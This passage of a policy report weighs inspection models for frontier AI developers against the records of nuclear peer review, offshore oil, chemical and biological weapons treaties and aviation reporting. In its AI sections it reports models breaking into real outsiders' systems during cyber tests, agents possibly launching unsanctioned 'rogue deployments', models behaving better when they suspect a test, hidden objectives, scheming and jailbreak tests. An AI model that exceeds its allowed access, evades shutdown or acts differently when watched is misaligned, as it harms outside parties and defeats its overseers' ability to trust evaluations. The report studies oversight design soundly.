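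Political misuse is the most serious danger. The James Madison Institute warned that a regulatory choke point would inevitably become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it, and the events of June made the warning look reasonable. All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time.

However, the government withdrew Anthropic's models without a licensing law. A statute could have given the company more protection. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order takes effect at once but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The court can do so only if it finds substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent. Had that rule applied on 12 June, the order would have expired on 15 June unless the government had gone to court. The models were in fact unavailable for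 19 days. But such a law would help only if it also prevented the executive from returning to export controls whenever a judge seemed likely to refuse an extension.

### How it differs from supervised self-regulation

A government regulator would resemble Thomas's supervised body more than the slogans about self-policing suggest. Both would make the rules compulsory and give the government final authority. Either could use industry funding and specialists from outside the civil service. Even the FAA, which Amodei uses as his model, lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work.

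Thomas's design would meet several of ARI's conditions, including the rule that developers may not set the standards alone, but it would fail the condition on examination because the industry body would do most of the examining from the start.

A government regulator would draft the rules and examine the companies with its own staff, consulting the industry. Under Thomas's plan, an industry-funded body would do both, and government staff would mainly review its work. That requires fewer government experts, but they may not know enough to recognise a weak rule or a superficial examination. ARI would therefore have the government permanently carry out some of the examinations, even if good private examiners emerged, so that it could repeat their work and compare the results.

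## Can competitors inspect one another? The record of nuclear operators

Nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants for more than forty years, while government regulators continued their own inspections. Few other industries have let rival companies look so closely at work that could cause a catastrophe. Simpson and colleagues drew half their lessons for AI consortia from this record, which includes some serious failures.

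### Two accidents and two associations

On 28 March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. President Carter's commission called for strict government standards, but it also told the utilities to set and police their own standards. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit to which each utility contributes according to the number of reactors it owns.

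Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, credits one strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and an industry ultimatum that made membership in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) mandatory, though no law required utilities to join. Ellis, a retired admiral who had run INPO, recalled that utilities had cancelled 97 nuclear plants and lost billions of dollars. The Three Mile Island accident did not cause all of those losses, but it persuaded the companies that one more badly run plant could ruin the rest.

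Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, drew on well over a hundred interviews to describe what happened next. He thought safety practice before the accident was appalling and that INPO was a powerful force in changing it. The utilities were hostages because each one's future depended on how carefully the others ran their reactors. He calls the result "communitarian regulation", meaning roughly that companies hold one another to shared norms.

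In response to the Chernobyl accident of 1986, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. Its regional centres send teams of engineers from other operators to review a plant. One of these centres is at INPO's headquarters in Atlanta and covers the United States, Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and some plants in China, according to Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*.

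### One evaluation from start to finish

Around 2010, INPO evaluated each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were INPO's permanent inspectors, and another third were utility employees on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers who joined for that one visit and had to come from companies other than the one under inspection.

The team spent two weeks studying data the plant had sent in advance, then two weeks on site. Its members looked at operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and at whether the plant found and fixed its own mistakes. They watched control-room crews handle simulator exercises and, when the timing allowed, watched a reactor start up or shut down. INPO discouraged checklists because it did not want plants to tick boxes.

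Writing the report took another week, and reviewing it with INPO's president could take one more. The plant then had to say how it would address each problem. INPO followed up more closely with poor performers and arranged help from other utilities. If a problem held a lesson for the whole industry, INPO posted it on a private website without naming the plant.

INPO also graded each plant from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of sites received a 1, another 40 to 50% a 2, and 10 to 15% a 3 or a 4. A 5 meant problems so serious that the plant was supposed to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. These good grades may reflect a well-run industry or lenient examiners. Outsiders could not tell which, because INPO did not publish the grades.

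INPO has since added continuous monitoring. Every station reports the same data, and INPO sorts the stations into four categories by how much attention they need. In January 2026, just under 70% were in the category that needs the least, and INPO wanted to raise the share to 90% by 2030, as Gallier reports. This target gives INPO a reason to help weak stations improve, but it could also tempt INPO to move them to a better category too early.

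### Why utilities listen to INPO

INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant. Its influence depends on others who can put pressure on a company that ignores it, starting with the heads of other utilities.

At an annual conference, usually in November, INPO's president took the 26 utility chief executives into a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. These meetings made chief executives pay attention to individual reactors. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at the company's two nuclear reactors and knew less about its coal plants.

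A bad grade also cost a utility money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer for the industry, covers damage at a plant and the cost of lost power. Its staff could read the grades at INPO's office, and it charged lower premiums to sites with the best ones. A utility that left INPO had to tell the insurer and show how it would get equivalent oversight. The insurer's board would probably have considered withdrawing its cover, but by 2010 no utility had tried to leave.

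The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, can close a plant. INPO met NRC officials four times a year and told them when it found serious problems at a particular site. The NRC also relies on INPO to accredit the training programmes that federal rules require plants to have. According to Gallier, a panel of five, including at least three people from outside the nuclear utilities, decides every six years whether to renew a programme's accreditation, and the NRC reviews the process annually.

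*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, saying INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also cited the industry's strong safety culture in defending a plan to reduce NRC inspections. The reduction could weaken INPO, because a utility has less reason to fear a bad review if the regulator is less likely to act on it.

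### Peach Bottom

A confidential 1988 letter shows how these pressures work and how long they can take. Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote it to a director of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Austin (1988), a company executive, forwarded it to the NRC.

Pate dated the trouble to December 1984, when INPO's evaluators found that the plant was getting worse and warned the company's top executives. They reported that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. INPO returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a 5. Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The executives were so defensive at the meeting about the results that he sent another letter about it. In April 1986 he travelled to Philadelphia to express concern privately about an error with the control rods, which govern the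 nuclear reaction. At its next evaluation, that October, INPO found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

The improvement was misleading. In late 1986 the company put six engineers from General Electric on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers saw operators sleeping on duty and complained to managers. When the managers did not solve the problem, the engineers told the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because the agency no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run it safely, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

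The company then tried to limit what its peers could learn. At the chief executive's request, INPO had formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery, but the company sent its recovery plan to the NRC before properly reviewing it with the panel. In December 1987 it refused to let INPO see the records of its internal investigation. Pate telephoned the chief operating officer and insisted that INPO, as a safety organisation, had a right to the facts. After a long argument, the company let one INPO manager read the records at its headquarters.

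The records filled about seven inches of paper. Witnesses described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. The misconduct was more widespread than the company had told INPO or the panel. By then, INPO had evaluated the plant again and returned its rating to 5.

Pate addressed his letter to the company's board, bypassing its executives. He blamed top management, which had disciplined people at the plant but apparently nobody at headquarters. He also wanted the company to send copies to its insurer, the other utilities that owned part of Peach Bottom, and the NRC. Several senior executives lost their jobs. The NRC let the plant restart in 1989, after a shutdown that cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance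 to Plant Shut for Napping*.

INPO identified the right problem at Peach Bottom 27 months before the NRC acted, which is impressive. But the plant ran for more than a year after INPO gave it the lowest grade, and the decisive evidence came from contractors who worked there every night. INPO's greatest success, the removal of the executives, came only after the NRC had closed the plant. Pate's own chronology therefore supports giving INPO less credit than it gets from people in the industry, who came to see Peach Bottom as proof of its power, and from some later accounts, which say its concerns prompted the shutdown.

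### Reactor performance and the credit for it

US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island. In the three years to 2010, their capacity factor (the electricity they produced as a share of the maximum possible) stayed above 90%, Claims Journal reports. Ellis summarized the industry's results on a slide as "63/92, 7/0, 1/6th", which appears to mean that the capacity factor rose from 63% to 92%, a typical reactor's unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from seven a year to none, and workers' collective radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

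In 2002, for the sixth year in a row, more than half of US plants had no unplanned automatic shutdown, according to Electricity Forum's *U.S. Nuclear Energy Industry Retains Excellent Safety Rating*. The industry's goal for 2005 was one such shutdown per plant. INPO later set out to halve, between 2020 and 2030, the number of "consequential events", its term for the precursors of more serious events. INPO's Jeff Place, quoted by Gallier, says the industry has beaten its target every year.

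It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved, because every US utility with a reactor joined, leaving no similar plants outside it for comparison. Camacho describes 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Such a model has to assume how the plants would have run without INPO.

Lochbaum (2008), a critic of both INPO and the NRC, attributes the better performance to the combined work of the industry and the regulator. He mentions the NRC's maintenance rule, which required utilities to check whether their maintenance was effective. Plants also went longer between refuellings, and their staff gained experience. Utilities had a financial reason to avoid emergency shutdowns, too. Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple one at roughly $10 million.

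INPO probably deserves a good deal of credit for spreading the best plants' practices, because it was the main way operators shared them. But the capacity factor is a poor measure of INPO's effect on safety. A reactor may run without interruption because it is in excellent condition or because its owner is putting off repairs.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

One owner was putting off repairs in 2002 while the typical plant was setting records. In March of that year, workers at its Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, where only a thin steel lining still held back the pressure. According to the NRC, cooling water had seeped through cracks and evaporated, leaving behind boric acid that ate away the metal.

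FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, ordered an investigation that drew on more than 120 interviews and about 700 documents. At a public meeting with the NRC that August, the investigators said managers had focused on production and done the minimum to satisfy the rules, and so had come to accept worn and damaged equipment. The plant had combined good production with proper attention to safety in the late 1980s and early 1990s, but that attention later lapsed.

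INPO's evaluations had not prevented any of this, and the regulator did no better. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response* says that the NRC made two announcements on the same day in April 2002: that the corrosion had reduced safety margins more than any event since Three Mile Island, and that Davis-Besse was one of the country's top-performing plants. A second set of inspectors adds protection only if it looks for different things than the first, and both had missed years of corrosion.

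Lochbaum draws a harsher conclusion about INPO. Its standards are higher than the NRC's, so a plant that falls below the legal minimum has already fallen below INPO's. If INPO's enforcement worked, plants would improve before the regulator had to step in. He lists seven plants besides Davis-Besse where INPO failed to bring this about, among them Millstone in Connecticut and Salem in New Jersey. Most of the seven had been shut for more than a year. The list shows that Davis-Besse was not an isolated case, but it can't show how often INPO succeeded, because a plant that INPO turned around in time would not be on it.

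After Davis-Besse, INPO warned utilities in a confidential report that putting production ahead of safety might be a wider problem in the industry. The public learned of the warning only because somebody leaked the report to the New York Times (Schaefer, 2002, *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*). INPO's spokesman would not discuss the details. Executives might have resisted such a blunt report if they had expected their customers to read it. But confidentiality also left people living near the plants with no way to judge whether INPO's warnings worked.

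### Fukushima and the limits of WANO's reviews

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan, and a 14-metre tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The water disabled the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. Three years earlier, engineers at the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. Managers asked for further study instead of building defences.

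WANO's reviewers at the time concentrated on how well staff operated a plant and prevented accidents. They largely took for granted the plant's design and the official estimate of the worst flood it might face, so they could have found excellent operators at a plant with an inadequate sea wall. They also paid little attention to what the operators would do if prevention failed and the plant lost every source of power.

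Later in 2011, WANO's members agreed to review each plant at least every four years and to widen the reviews to include emergency preparedness, severe accident management, used fuel storage and some aspects of design. The changes closely matched the lessons that Ellis listed after the accident: long losses of power, cooling for used fuel, floods and earthquakes, hydrogen explosions and emergency planning. Peers had again corrected their methods after a disaster, but they had shared the industry's assumptions beforehand. Engineers from other utilities are better at noticing that a plant falls short of normal practice than at noticing that normal practice is wrong.

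WANO also has weaker backing than INPO, because it has no single regulator to turn to and its members' chief executives do not all belong to one national industry. According to Gallier, INPO has lent WANO staff and is helping it adopt continuous monitoring similar to INPO's. WANO has kept working through political conflict, although Russia's war in Ukraine led several utilities to move from its Moscow centre to its Paris centre.

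### The attempt to copy INPO offshore

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started the largest offshore oil spill in US history. The presidential commission that investigated it recommended that oil companies create a safety institute modeled on INPO to supplement government regulation. The commission wanted the institute to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group, which had a record of opposing stricter safety rules.

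The companies set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute. In 2016 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government, called for an independent organisation with no advocacy role (Oil & Gas Journal, *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization*, 2016). The Center's director replied that the Center already ran several of the programmes the committee wanted and would "love for everybody to be a member" (Oil & Gas Journal, *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, 2016).

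Seven years later the Center was still part of the lobbying group, and companies could still drill without joining the Center. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) found that the Center's members accounted for about 60% of production in federal waters. The study is fairly positive about the Center's work. The Center sits on the technical side of the American Petroleum Institute, away from the lobbyists, and sharing the Institute's administration has let it spend its money on safety. It cut its membership fee to a nominal amount, which brought in smaller companies, and it helps members share data and good practice.

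The Center has had its clearest effect in a role the government gave it. After the spill, the regulator required offshore operators to have a safety management system and to let accredited outside auditors check it. The regulator then approved the Center as the first, and for a time the only, body that could accredit those auditors, according to Offshore's *SEMS, safety audits loom large after recent government mandates*.

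Because membership is partial, the Center's statistics can miss deaths. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore safety, counted 12 occupational deaths in US offshore operations from 2020 to 2024 and found only three of them in the Center's reports. Most of the missing deaths the blog describes happened at companies outside the Center, although it says one occurred during work for a member. Several large drilling contractors had not joined, including Transocean, which had owned the Deepwater Horizon.

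The oil industry had warned that INPO's model would not fit it well. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few designs, whereas drilling moves from site to site and uses many technologies. Oil & Gas Journal noted that oil companies also had more reason than regulated utilities to worry about antitrust law and about exposing trade secrets. These differences help explain why rivals did not start inspecting one another's rigs, but not why the companies chose to make the Center part of a lobbying group.

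### How AI developers differ from utilities

In his talk, Ellis discussed why INPO's success can't be replicated, and most of his reasons apply to AI. US utilities were regional companies that seldom competed for the same customers. They used nearly identical technology and had few secrets to protect from one another. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, sell similar products to the same customers, and an engineer who spent two weeks inside a rival's laboratory could bring back very valuable ideas. The nuclear industry now faces a similar problem, as several start-ups with new reactor designs hesitate to join INPO.

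The small number of AI companies makes the problem worse. About 13 of the 20 people on an INPO team were utility employees, whom INPO could choose from 26 companies. If the three founders of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI inspected one another in the same way, the employees inspecting each company would come from its two closest competitors. Each company would also know that the one it was inspecting would soon inspect it. They might be lenient with one another, or use a harsh report to delay a competitor's product.

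In nuclear power, fear of a common disaster overcame some of these temptations. An accident in Japan led Germany to close its own reactors. AI has not yet had an accident that threatened every developer's business at once, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 did not drive customers away from the whole industry. Developers say they share a reputation, but the utilities founded INPO after they had already lost plants and money.

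AI developers also have no equivalent of the nuclear insurer. They could create a mutual insurer that covered large losses and accepted only companies that submitted to inspection. It would influence them only if they needed the cover, which depends on whether courts or legislators make them pay for the harm their models do. And without a licensing regulator, a developer with the equivalent of a 5, INPO's lowest rating, could keep operating, as Peach Bottom did in 1986 before the NRC closed it the following year.

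Peer inspection may also be too slow. An INPO evaluation lasted five or six weeks, longer than the 30 days that Hassabis's proposal allows for testing a model before release. INPO returned only every two years, and developers replace their models far more often than that. Peer reviewers would therefore do better to examine how a company works than to judge each model. They could check whether staff carry out the tests that company policy requires, whether managers act on bad results, and whether engineers who raise an alarm get an answer. INPO's evaluators answered similar questions well at Peach Bottom.

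An AI consortium could adopt some of INPO's methods without requiring developers to show their rivals anything secret. It could grade its members on a common scale and announce the grades at a meeting of all the chief executives. It could insist on reporting to a company's board when the executives would not listen. It could also use permanent inspectors instead of rivals' employees. INPO recruited its permanent inspectors by matching the industry's pay, and its 2010 budget of $99 million supported about 400 people. At the salaries Thomas estimates for AI engineers, the same sum would pay for only about a quarter as many. Permanent inspectors would also gradually fall behind the latest methods, which is partly why INPO borrowed people from its members.

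## What an inspector would have to see inside an AI company

US utilities could let INPO's teams study their reactors for weeks because there was little in them for a rival to steal. An inspector at an AI company might need to see some of the industry's most valuable secrets, depending on the question. The inspector needs only the chatbot to find out whether it will explain how to make a nerve agent, but needs the company's internal records to find out whether the company is automating its own research.

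The table runs from the least intrusive kind of access to the most.

| Access | What it can establish | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Whether the company's argument holds together | Only what the company chooses to print |
| The released model | How the product behaves, including under attack | Little about the model, though the developer may learn the inspector's tests |
| A version with safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who got past its protections | Dangerous capabilities, and how much work the safeguards do |
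| Internal models | Risks that exist before any release, including from the company's own AI agents | How far ahead the company is and what it plans to sell |
| Training records | How the company made the model, with how much computing power, and how fast it is progressing | The methods a competitor would most like to copy |
| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the company's policies and managers act on warnings | Potentially anything the staff know, including who complained |

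A company's published report can include facts that embarrass it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. But Anthropic had to notice the gap before it could disclose it.

Outsiders can at least check the reasoning. In May, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

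Testing a model without its safeguards gives stronger evidence but can cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards and with internet access. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default. An inspectorate would need test facilities that could contain the models, and a small consortium might struggle to build them.

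Preparing records for an inspector can also reveal incidents that a company has overlooked. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents in which its models broke into outsiders' systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August 2026, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

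### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API that paying customers use. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models that might have interrupted the tests.

The Claude models did well at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were weaker than two of OpenAI's models, o3 and o4-mini, at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more false statements. On tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal against its instructions, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Anthropic in turn found that OpenAI's models could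 resist misuse better, and OpenAI said it was already working on this.

The comparison was rough. OpenAI's staff had found some of the trick prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models and then replayed them against Claude, so Claude may have had weaknesses that nobody looked for. An automatic grader also made mistakes that affected one of the jailbreak results. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions and said that its deliberately difficult tests did not measure how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use. It had launched a newer model, GPT-5, before the results appeared.

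The exercise shows that direct competitors can test each other's products without giving away much. Almost anyone could have bought the same access, apart from the relaxed safeguards, so it was closer to an exchange of product reviews than to an inspection. Neither company saw the other's unreleased models or training records, or could check whether the other followed its own safety policy. The main benefit was that each company faced tests it had not written, including some on subjects OpenAI had not prioritized, such as whistleblowing by a model.

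### METR's work inside the companies

METR has had more access to AI companies than any competitor could get. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the AI agents that the companies used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. The companies also shared information about how they used and monitored AI.

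METR investigated whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Testing a released product could not have answered this question. METR concluded that agents plausibly could start one on a small scale, but that they lacked the means to make it very hard to shut down.

The companies could not veto the public report, but each could leave the pilot unannounced at any point before it approved the use of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined, disliked METR's findings and left. METR also admits that it omitted some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It needed their goodwill to be let in again. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to be tactful.

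METR has also reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents.

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and they did not credit its safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

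Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review and did neither. It had agreed to those terms before 15 October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members, with company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that they could publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic could still require redactions.

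### The November assessment and its missing evidence

METR's largest inspection so far asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes measurements from each stage of training, the computing power used in each area, the test scores of internal models and forecasts for a future one.

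METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The published evidence rests mainly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. An outsider with only these numbers could conclude either that research had doubled in speed or that its speed had hardly changed.

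The redaction terms in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) let Anthropic remove any non-public information, but METR could tell readers when it did. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

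The access corrected the public record. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

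A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White confirmed that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to supply the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

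Keeping the evidence from the public is defensible, since competitors would read it too. The IAEA also keeps much of what its inspectors learn confidential, but they report to a board of governments that can act on their findings. METR had nobody in authority to show its evidence to. Under Thomas's plan for a supervised industry body, or with a government regulator, a public official could read the full report without publishing it. A consortium run by the developers alone would have the same problem as METR unless its members agreed to let an outside authority read the full reports.

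### Models that suspect a test

Unlike uranium, which weighs the same whether or not an inspector is present, an AI model may recognise that a scenario is artificial and behave better than it would in actual use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise such scenarios more often than the company believes.

A model that behaves perfectly during a test may be safe, or it may have noticed the test. Inspectors can therefore rely much more on a failed test, such as one in which the model tries to deceive its operators, than on a clean one. Yet a certificate or a permission to release depends on clean results.

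In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal signals associated with test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests. An outsider who can only send prompts to a model could not run that experiment.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes another exercise that year in which deeper access helped. The company trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not. Four teams are a small sample, and Anthropic had planted the flaw, but the result suggests that inspectors need more than access to a released product to find a hidden objective.

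Inspectors could also study records of real work, where there are fewer cues that a model is being tested. Reading these records would expose the private conversations of employees and customers.

A model can also mistake real systems for a simulation. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. Inspectors need to make sure that nothing in a test is real before they tell a model so.

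### Inspectors in chemical plants

Chemical companies once faced a similar choice between proving that they were harmless and protecting their secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and provides for international inspections of commercial plants. Many of those plants handle chemicals that could be used to make either pesticides or nerve agents.

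The chemical industry helped to design the inspections. During the 1980s its representatives advised the negotiators, and companies hosted trial inspections to see which procedures would work and which would reveal too much. The companies wanted to avoid any association with poison gas. They also wanted their own governments to join the treaty, because it restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it.

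One result was managed access, a set of rules that lets inspectors see what they need to check while protecting other secrets. The rules matter most in a challenge inspection, which one member state can demand at a site in another with as little as 12 hours' notice, as Wasil notes. The host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It may also restrict sample analysis to testing for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. These limits allow a company to show that it is not making a nerve agent without revealing its actual products.

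If the host withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way. Without that duty, a host could use managed access to refuse inspection.

Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so companies can evidently tolerate them. There is little evidence about harder cases, because no member demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. US law also allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, an exception that other governments could copy for AI.

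### Why the biological protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and vaccine plants, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch violators and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

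The main US association of drug companies had opposed routine visits, but commercial secrecy was only one of the obstacles. The US government also wanted to protect its work on defences against biological weapons, and some countries wanted the protocol to loosen controls on exports.

The treaties differ largely because of what an inspector can learn from a sample. A chemical arsenal requires large quantities of known compounds, and a machine can look for those compounds and ignore everything else. Microbes multiply, so a biological weapon can start from a vial, and a factory can grow it in the same tanks it uses for vaccines. An inspector might find nothing suspicious in a factory that had made a weapon a month earlier. Sampling would also have put drug companies' research at risk, because a strain of microbe may take years to develop and anyone who takes a few cells can grow more.

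Politics also mattered. The chemical industry helped write inspection rules it could tolerate, and its American association later lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. Negotiators on biological weapons never won comparable support from American drug companies.

### Managed access for AI

A frontier model is more like a microbe than a chemical, because a thief who copies its weights has the whole product and the same computers can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. METR's November assessment also suggests that an inspector can most need the same evidence that a competitor most wants.

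An inspector can answer some narrow questions about AI without learning how a model works, such as whether a developer ran a required test, whether a model scored above a threshold, or whether chips are missing from a data centre. Consortia and agencies would do well to start with these questions.

The chemical rules suggest some methods for harder questions. Inspectors could work only on the developer's equipment, as METR's team does. They could choose transcripts at random, with customers' names removed. Software that both sides had examined could search the training records and report only whether automated research had used more than an agreed share of the company's computing power, keeping the total secret. This resembles a chemical analysis that looks only for listed compounds. Somebody would still have to verify that the records were complete.

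The inspectors must be able to keep secrets too. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by code name. A body with hundreds of staff from many countries would find it harder to keep such secrets, and governments would fear that some inspectors were spies. That fear would be greatest between the United States and China, whose inspection of each other would be most useful.

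Unlike the chemical treaty, METR's terms with Anthropic include no duty to offer a substitute for withheld evidence. When Anthropic removed evidence from the November assessment, METR could describe the gap, but the redaction terms did not require Anthropic to satisfy readers in another way, such as by letting a few cleared officials or a second evaluator read the original.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions also limits what a consortium can do through peer review. If training records could speed up other developers' work, those developers' employees should not read them. Competitors could continue to test one another's released models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Permanent inspectors or third-party evaluators would have to examine the rest, and they would have to agree not to join another developer until what they had learned was out of date. That might take only a year or two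 in AI, but a good engineer who accepted the restriction would still give up a great deal of pay.

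## Will companies report their own failures? The record of aviation

Inspectors see only part of what goes wrong inside a company. They must learn about the rest from people who were there, and those people may have broken a rule or work for someone who did. US aviation has spent fifty years persuading such people to report what they know, and AI companies now cite its methods.

### Reports to NASA

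In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later TWA Flight 514 hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* includes both events in its history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975, but pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead.

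Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all report. Two analysts with experience in aviation read each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can alert whoever can fix it, without revealing who reported it. They may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it, as proof of filing, and remove all other identifying details. The most useful reports go into a database that anyone can search, and NASA destroys the originals.

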